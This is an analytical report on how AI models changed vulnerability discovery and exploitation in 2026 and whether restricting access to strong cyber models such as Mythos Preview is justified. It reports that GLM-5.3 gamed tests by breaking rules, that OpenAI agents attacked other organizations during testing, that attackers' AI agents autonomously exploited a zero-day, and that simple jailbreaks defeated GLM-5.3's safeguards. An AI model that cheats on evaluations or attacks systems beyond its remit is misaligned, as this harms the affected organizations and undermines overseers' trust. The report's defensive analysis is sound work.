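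Whether the 800 servers gained more than the 200 lost depends on how likely attackers were to find the flaw on their own. If the flaw would have stayed hidden for another decade, publishing it may have done more harm than good in the short run. If attackers were about to find it with the same models, the vendor protected 800 servers from a zero-day attack. Nobody can observe which would have happened, so the number of flaws fixed is only a rough measure of how much safer users are.

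### How did attacks change across all software?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers flaws in all kinds of software from January 2025 to August 2026. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). The monthly average rose by two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. However, attackers had exploited only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

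Zero-day attacks rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. If these zero-days are part of the same totals, flaws that attackers first used after a fix was available rose from fewer than 3 a month to more than 6. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the researchers as attributing the increase to the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Exploited flaws that Google rates as high-risk grew from 28 in 2025 to 75 in eight months. The researchers say it is possible that attackers are using AI to study patches and announcements.

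Flaws that defenders find can also help attackers. An AI agent from the company Hacktron discovered one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within a week.

Google also found that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. This difference may be due more to researchers' choices than to the models, because researchers tend to have AI agents search the most sensitive code. Google could identify only some of the flaws that AI found.

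*The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), from Cisco's Talos group, reports that by the end of September, CVE records had increased by 105% in a year and entries in CISA's public catalog of exploited flaws by 37%. Catalog entries had already grown by 30% the year before. CISA listed 29% of the 2026 flaws in the catalog on the day they became public, only a slightly higher share than in 2025. Rosendahl takes this as a sign that zero-day attacks haven't increased sharply.

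*There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), another Talos article, adds that about six weeks after Microsoft's September release, attackers had used 3 of its 975 flaws. That number may grow with more time.

| Source of the data | What it counts | Period | Change in exploited flaws | Change in published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosk | Glasswing companies' flaws that attackers used within three months | Flaws published up to May 2026 | No clear change | Up by at least two thirds |
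| VulnCheck | Its own catalog | First half of 2026, against the previous half-year | Up 10% | Up 45% |
| Talos | CISA's catalog, including old flaws | Up to September 2026, against a year earlier | Up 37% | Up 105% |
| Google | Exploited flaws that Google recorded | January to August 2026, against the monthly average for 2025 | Up 67% | Doubled between January and August |

The VulnCheck figures come from The Next Web. It also reports that roughly 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, barely changed from 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

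Much of the disagreement probably comes from timing. VulnCheck's data end in June, before the largest increase in disclosures, while Google's and Talos's continue through the summer. Mosk's count of attacks ends with flaws published in May and covers only 13 companies, so attacks could have increased later or on other companies' products. The sources also cover different attacks. CISA's catalog focuses on software the US government uses and lists few of the attacks on Chinese routers that VulnCheck records.

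Definitions of a zero-day also vary. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls a flaw a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was public, while Mosk goes by the date of the CVE record. A flaw that got its CVE number late could therefore be a zero-day for Mosk but not for Google.

Security firms also disagree about how fast attackers are. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes third-quarter data from Rapid7, while VulnCheck's median time to exploitation for the first half of the year was 80 days. The two firms track different sets of flaws, and a list of recent, serious flaws will make attackers look faster than one that includes old router flaws. But all four sources in the table show that the number of published flaws grew faster than the number exploited.

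### Attackers who found flaws with AI

The earliest case was in May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a criminal group that had an exploit for an unknown flaw in a popular open-source system administration tool. The flaw let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but its own mistakes probably got in the way, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google reported the flaw to the vendor, which released a patch.

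Google had "high confidence" that a model helped the group both find the flaw and write the exploit. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) lists the clues in the code, including excessive explanatory comments and a made-up severity score. These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. The flaw came from an unchecked assumption in the login process, a kind of mistake that both models and people can spot.

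A case that Amazon uncovered in November provides stronger evidence. Attackers with suspected links to China used Cairn, an open-source framework for AI penetration testing, against universities. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Cairn's agents failed to break in for a day, then exploited a zero-day in MONAI Label, an AI program for medical images. *Cairn AI Framework Used in Autonomous Zero-Day Exploitation* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the agents found the flaw and took full control of a server without human guidance.

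Amazon's account covers the agents' failed attempts as well as the successful one, so it doesn't depend on the style of the code. The link to China is less certain than the role of AI. No patched release was available when The Hacker News published *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). CISA has listed the flaw as exploited, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

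AI's role is least certain in attacks on MiCollab, a business communications product from Mitel. *Mitel MiCollab Zero-Days Exploited in Suspected AI-Assisted Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that attackers used unknown flaws to steal data, apparently for extortion, and that the consulting firm Accenture thinks AI probably helped them. CISA added five MiCollab flaws to its catalog, which is evidence that the attacks happened but not of how the attackers found the flaws.

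Attackers also use AI to exploit flaws that are already public. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in November, Google described a framework that exploited patched flaws without human input. Both government-backed groups and criminals are increasingly adopting AI, according to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026). Microsoft linked another tool, CyberStrikeAI, to a break-in at an internet provider, where the attackers planted hidden control programs on three servers within 13 minutes (*Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, The Hacker News, 2026). That attack is better evidence of attackers' speed than of their ability to find new flaws.

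These cases are a minimum, because using AI doesn't always leave traces. Google recognized the May exploit partly by its comments, which a more careful group would have deleted. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter, but that figure can include only incidents in which somebody noticed the use of AI.

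### Harms that take longer to appear

Attackers who find a flaw may keep it for months while they build an exploit or wait for a valuable target. Mosk points out that the zero-days used between April and September were largely developed before Glasswing launched. Exploits that attackers began building with AI during the summer may not appear until 2027. The main benefit to defenders could take just as long to appear. If companies are finding flaws before attackers do, the number of zero-day attacks should eventually fall. The Glasswing companies see only about four such attacks a month, so even a large change would be hard to detect in half a year.

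Some attacks have probably happened already without anyone noticing. For Chinese products, the first evidence of attacks typically appears about six months after a flaw is published. If that delay continues, evidence of attacks on a Chinese router flaw published at the end of September 2026 would first appear in late March 2027. Stolen data can also do harm long after a break-in.

Unpatched machines will remain vulnerable even longer. Rosendahl found that a third of the flaws CISA listed as exploited dated from 2025 or earlier. Attackers will probably keep using flaws from 2026 for years, and there are about twice as many flaws from 2026 as from 2025. If attackers have so far ignored most of these flaws because they lack time, AI agents that write and launch exploits could let them use many more.

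Attackers may also get better models. They had no access to Mythos Preview during the period Mosk studied, so the results can't show what happens once their models are as good as the defenders'.

Dontje expects the number of new flaws to decline eventually, partly because vendors will use AI to check new code before releasing it. Attackers would then have fewer new flaws to find, but they could still exploit old ones on unpatched systems.

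## Is restricting access justified?

If attackers and software makers all got the same powerful model on the same day, the attackers would have an advantage because they could use their first working exploit that night, long before the software makers could get a fix to users. Restricted access is meant to offset this advantage by giving defenders the model first.

### The case for a head start

Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers did. When people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some feared that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now a routine part of securing open-source software. Models could likewise check new code before release. The dangerous period comes before that, while software in use still contains flaws accumulated over decades and anyone with the model can look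 for them. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could gain the most in this period if AI companies release models carelessly.

An open release in April would also have made many more people capable of serious attacks. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find flaws that let an attacker run code over a network. They left it working overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning. Skilled groups could already do this without the model, so an open release would have helped less skilled attackers most.

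A head start is practical because a few companies make the operating systems, browsers and cloud services that most people use. A few dozen organizations can therefore fix flaws for billions of people. And a developer that turns out to have been too cautious can widen access later, whereas it can never take back a model whose weights it has published, a point made in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

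Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted this reasoning despite having to wait for access. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* calls the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

Giving chosen organizations a head start works only if the developer's lead lasts until fixes reach users, those organizations can fix the flaws they find, and attackers don't get access to the model. The last condition gets harder to meet as more organizations join, and by June about 200 had access.

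Competitors can also copy part of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at Graphistry suggested that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The suggestion is unproven, and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. Restricting access should make a model harder to distill, because fewer people can collect its answers. But limiting the number of customers does not prevent a model from causing harm while its developer uses it internally. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked other organizations during testing in July.

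### Who gets left out

A fix to Firefox or Linux protects everyone who installs it, including people whose employers never had access to the model. An organization that writes its own software benefits much less from other people's fixes, and a small one may have nobody looking for flaws. Chinese companies couldn't join Glasswing, although people in many countries use phones and routers they make.

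Anthropic has since dealt with much of this objection, but slowly. OSS Scanner and wider access to its Mythos models arrived only in October. By then anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3, a comparable model from Z.ai, for more than five weeks, so the companies and researchers who had to wait got little or no head start.

Safeguards on public models also do the most harm to people who follow the rules. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after safeguards on US models blocked its requests. Vetting people in advance partly solves this problem, because the developer can then block fewer of their requests. But the review takes days or weeks, and an organization dealing with a break-in may not have that long.

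### The antitrust and marketing objections

Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Glasswing could be an illegal cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Glasswing's members share technical data and best practices, and the Justice Department says exchanging information can break the law even if nobody fixes prices.

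Singh also thinks a court could see the program as a joint refusal to deal with competitors. Google can use Mythos Preview to secure its browser while smaller rivals can't, and CrowdStrike has a tool that smaller security firms lack. Once similar models become public, the excluded companies' products may be easier to attack. A court could find such a refusal illegal "per se", without weighing its benefits, so good security reasons might not be a defense.

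This argument depends on who chose the members. A single supplier can usually decide whom to sell to, and Singh gives no evidence that the partners helped Anthropic decide. The competitive harm also seems to have been brief for some large companies. Singh names Oracle as missing from the program, but by the summer Oracle was publishing about 719 flaws a month.

Singh doesn't want to end the program. Its members could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which formally states whether the department plans to challenge an arrangement. Through the review, the department could limit how long the exclusive access lasts, restrict the shared information to security matters, and check that partners don't use the model to improve their other products. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it quickly handled such requests from medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate.

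Some critics suspect that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos for publicity. Singh recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, as possibly "too dangerous", but the large-scale harms OpenAI had warned of did not follow its release. AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws, quotes curl's creator as calling the excitement over Mythos "primarily marketing". Only one of the five flaws Mythos reported in curl was a real vulnerability.

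Willison thought the caution was justified in this case, though he agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention. He had checked one of Anthropic's examples himself, tracing the OpenBSD fix to 27-year-old code. The claim's marketing value doesn't make it false, and AISI's tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was much better at attacks than earlier models. AISLE also has a commercial reason to play down a competitor's model.

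### Could small models have found the same flaws?

If cheap public models can find what Mythos Preview found, restricting access to it burdens defenders without doing much to stop attackers. AISLE's founder, Fort, tested whether they can within two days of the announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight smaller models the one function that contained the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw. He told them that the function handled login data from the network and that a length value came from the incoming message. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, compared with at least $25 for Mythos Preview.

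The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of eight models worked out the whole problem from the relevant code, and another worked out most of it. A model that had correctly assessed the FreeBSD flaw called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios". Fort concludes that no single model is best at every security task, and that the software and expertise around a model matter more than the model.

A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD's function after the fix. Fort ran six models three times each on both the unpatched and patched versions.

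| Model | Reported a flaw in the original code | Reported a flaw in the fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 each | 3 of 3 each |

The three models in the last row reported a flaw every time, whether or not it was there, so their success on the original code is little evidence that they recognized it. In a search of a whole project, such false alarms would make the real flaw hard to find. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions and one of them is flawed. A model that always recognizes the flaw, but also flags 15% of harmless functions, would produce about 1,500 false alarms. In the tests by Dahiya and colleagues, 15% was the lowest false-alarm rate of any model.

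The security company Semgrep tested several models on a flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports that no model found the flaw when it had to examine the whole file. When given only the faulty function, the models came closer but still weren't reliable. According to Semgrep, models can find the flaw reliably if the prompt describes exactly how it works, and AISLE's prompts did this. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar criticism.

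Fort acknowledges that the small-model tests weren't searches of whole projects. He argues that good software can narrow the search and then run cheap models on everything that remains. AISLE's results support this better than those tests. Since mid-2025 it has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, to find more than 180 flaws with CVE records in over 30 projects. AISLE says it was credited with five CVEs in an April release of the encryption library OpenSSL. Anthropic was credited with one, a flaw that AISLE had reported and fixed 63 days earlier. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* also found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder targets, but that a good harness closed most of the gap.

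So a skilled team could find serious flaws in April without Mythos Preview, and well-funded attackers probably could too. The restriction did more to hold back people who couldn't build a system like AISLE's, because Mythos Preview needed only a simple harness and a one-paragraph prompt.

None of this evidence shows that small models could build the exploits. Fort asked the models how to fit a FreeBSD attack into less space than it seemed to need. None thought of Mythos Preview's solution, although several suggested others, which nobody tested. He considers this kind of invention Mythos Preview's real advantage. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that attempts to reproduce Mythos Preview's findings cast doubt on how exclusive its abilities were, but not on its overall performance.

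### GLM-5.3

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced a much stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.3, on August 14 and released its weights about two weeks later. The company says it searched 269 real projects with the model and found 2,436 vulnerabilities, including 1,097 of medium to high severity. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the vulnerabilities included flaws in operating systems and browser engines, and that some were about 40 years old. The count is Z.ai's own, and maintainers would probably accept fewer. But Z.ai's searches covered whole projects, unlike the small-model tests.

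KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 out of 16 without hints, or about 60%, though the test conditions may have differed. Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and confirming flaws than at exploiting them in depth.

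The two GLM models share a base model, so the improvement came from later training. According to KrASIA, Z.ai describes the security skills as "emergent", a result of broader training. But Axios reports that the company trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice. If practice caused the improvement, other groups with enough computing power could probably do the same with an existing open-weight model.

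Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and announced that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 working exploits in 410 attempts (12%), against 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also used simple techniques to get around the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They conclude that GLM-5.3 gives attackers significantly more capability, but acknowledge that defenders can use it too.

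Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that models without strong safeguards are dangerous. But CAISI had independently judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Irregular's test results were more mixed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at some multistage attacks but broke the rules in other tests, so some of its scores may be too high.

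Attacks were expected after the release of GLM-5.3, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found that by October 6, more than a month later, nobody had publicly linked a serious one to the model. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of publicly linked attacks is weak evidence so far, because attackers may need months to prepare and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

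### How long did the lead last?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. The table shows how soon other developers released comparable models.

| Model | Release | Days after April 7 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with safeguards | April | Under 24 | Matched Mythos Preview on AISI's short tasks, but was far worse at exploits |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight | June 16 | 70 | About as good as Claude Opus 4.6, from February |
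| GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards | July | 85 to 115 | Did better than the newer Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests |
| GLM-5.3, open-weight | About August 28 | About 143 | Built nearly as many exploits as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test |

By this measure, the lead over models that attackers could download and use freely lasted a little under five months. Launch partners had a few weeks more, because they were already using Mythos Preview in March.

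Other estimates measure how many months open-weight models trail the best closed models. AISI put the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI found a gap of about four months for GLM-5.2 and later gave a similar figure for GLM-5.3. But Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February. If that is right, GLM-5.3 was closer to Opus 4.6 than to Mythos Preview, and an open-weight model would have been expected to match Mythos Preview in October or November.

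The results probably disagree because Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, while Anthropic counted working exploits. Exploits were the main reason for restricting Mythos Preview, so the lead of under five months is more relevant here, though it relies on Anthropic's own test.

Anthropic's disclosure process could take about five months for a single flaw. Its April policy allowed 90 days for a fix and up to 45 more before publication, a total of 135 days. A vendor that received a report after May 30 could still have been working on the fix, within its deadline, when GLM-5.3 came out.

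Many open-source projects needed much longer. If reports and patches arrived at a steady pace between Anthropic's May and November counts, maintainers had received about 3,700 findings by late August, and about 420 (11%) had a known patch. People using GLM-5.3 could probably also find some of the confirmed flaws that Anthropic hadn't reported yet, since different models tend to find the same bugs.

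Companies with paid security staff could use the lead time much better than the volunteer projects could. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, and its browser updates itself on most people's computers, so for a company like that it was long enough to help. A few more months would have done little for the volunteer projects, which would need years to clear their backlog at their current pace.

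Some defenders kept some advantage after GLM-5.3, because by August they had newer models than Mythos Preview. As long as open-weight models stay several months behind, defenders with the newest models can search for flaws first each time a better model appears. This head start helps only the organizations that have access, and only if they can fix one batch of flaws before the next model finds more.

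### Comparing the options

| Option | Who uses or supports it | What would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Z.ai, after a short delay; Lambert doubts the case for a ban | Defenders fix more with the model than attackers exploit |
| Public release with safeguards | Anthropic and OpenAI, for most of their models | Safeguards stop determined attackers and rarely block honest users |
| Vetted tiers | Anthropic and OpenAI, for their strongest cyber abilities | Vetting is fast and accurate, and small organizations can pass it |
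| Timed delay | Z.ai, for about two weeks | Most fixes reach users before the delay ends |
| Government licensing | Dario Amodei is open to a form of it | Officials can measure the danger quickly, and other countries adopt similar rules |

Open release has advantages for defenders. AISI points out that people can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work, and count on it not to change or disappear. But attackers get the same advantages and can use the model where nobody is monitoring them.

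Delaying a release helps only if it gives developers enough time to fix the flaws. A researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen in Reuters believed that Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Two weeks could help a company like Google, which can fix a flaw in Chrome within days, but few volunteer projects could do much in that time. Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive security functions. Anthropic easily got around the model's safeguards, which suggests that this limit won't hold now that the weights are public.

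*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the permanent ones at Anthropic and OpenAI, which require organizations to register before using their most capable models for security work. Permanent limits on any particular level of ability are hard to justify. If GLM-5.3 will answer a question, blocking the same question on Claude does little to stop a determined attacker but still hinders defenders. The block may stop less determined attackers, because GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and is too large to run on most people's computers.

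The argument for restriction is stronger for the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, because open-weight models are still months behind them. For models with such a lead, vetted tiers look like the best of the five options, provided that small organizations can get access early and the developer relaxes the limits as comparable open-weight models appear. Public release with safeguards could replace the tiers if the safeguards were good enough, but Anthropic's pause in November shows that the company doesn't think its classifiers are ready for its next models.

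Government licensing would take these decisions away from companies that profit from them. But officials would need a reliable way to judge each model, and CAISI and Epoch AI differ by two or three months on how far behind GLM-5.3 is. In June, while the Trump administration was debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. A US license requirement also could not have directly stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 from China.
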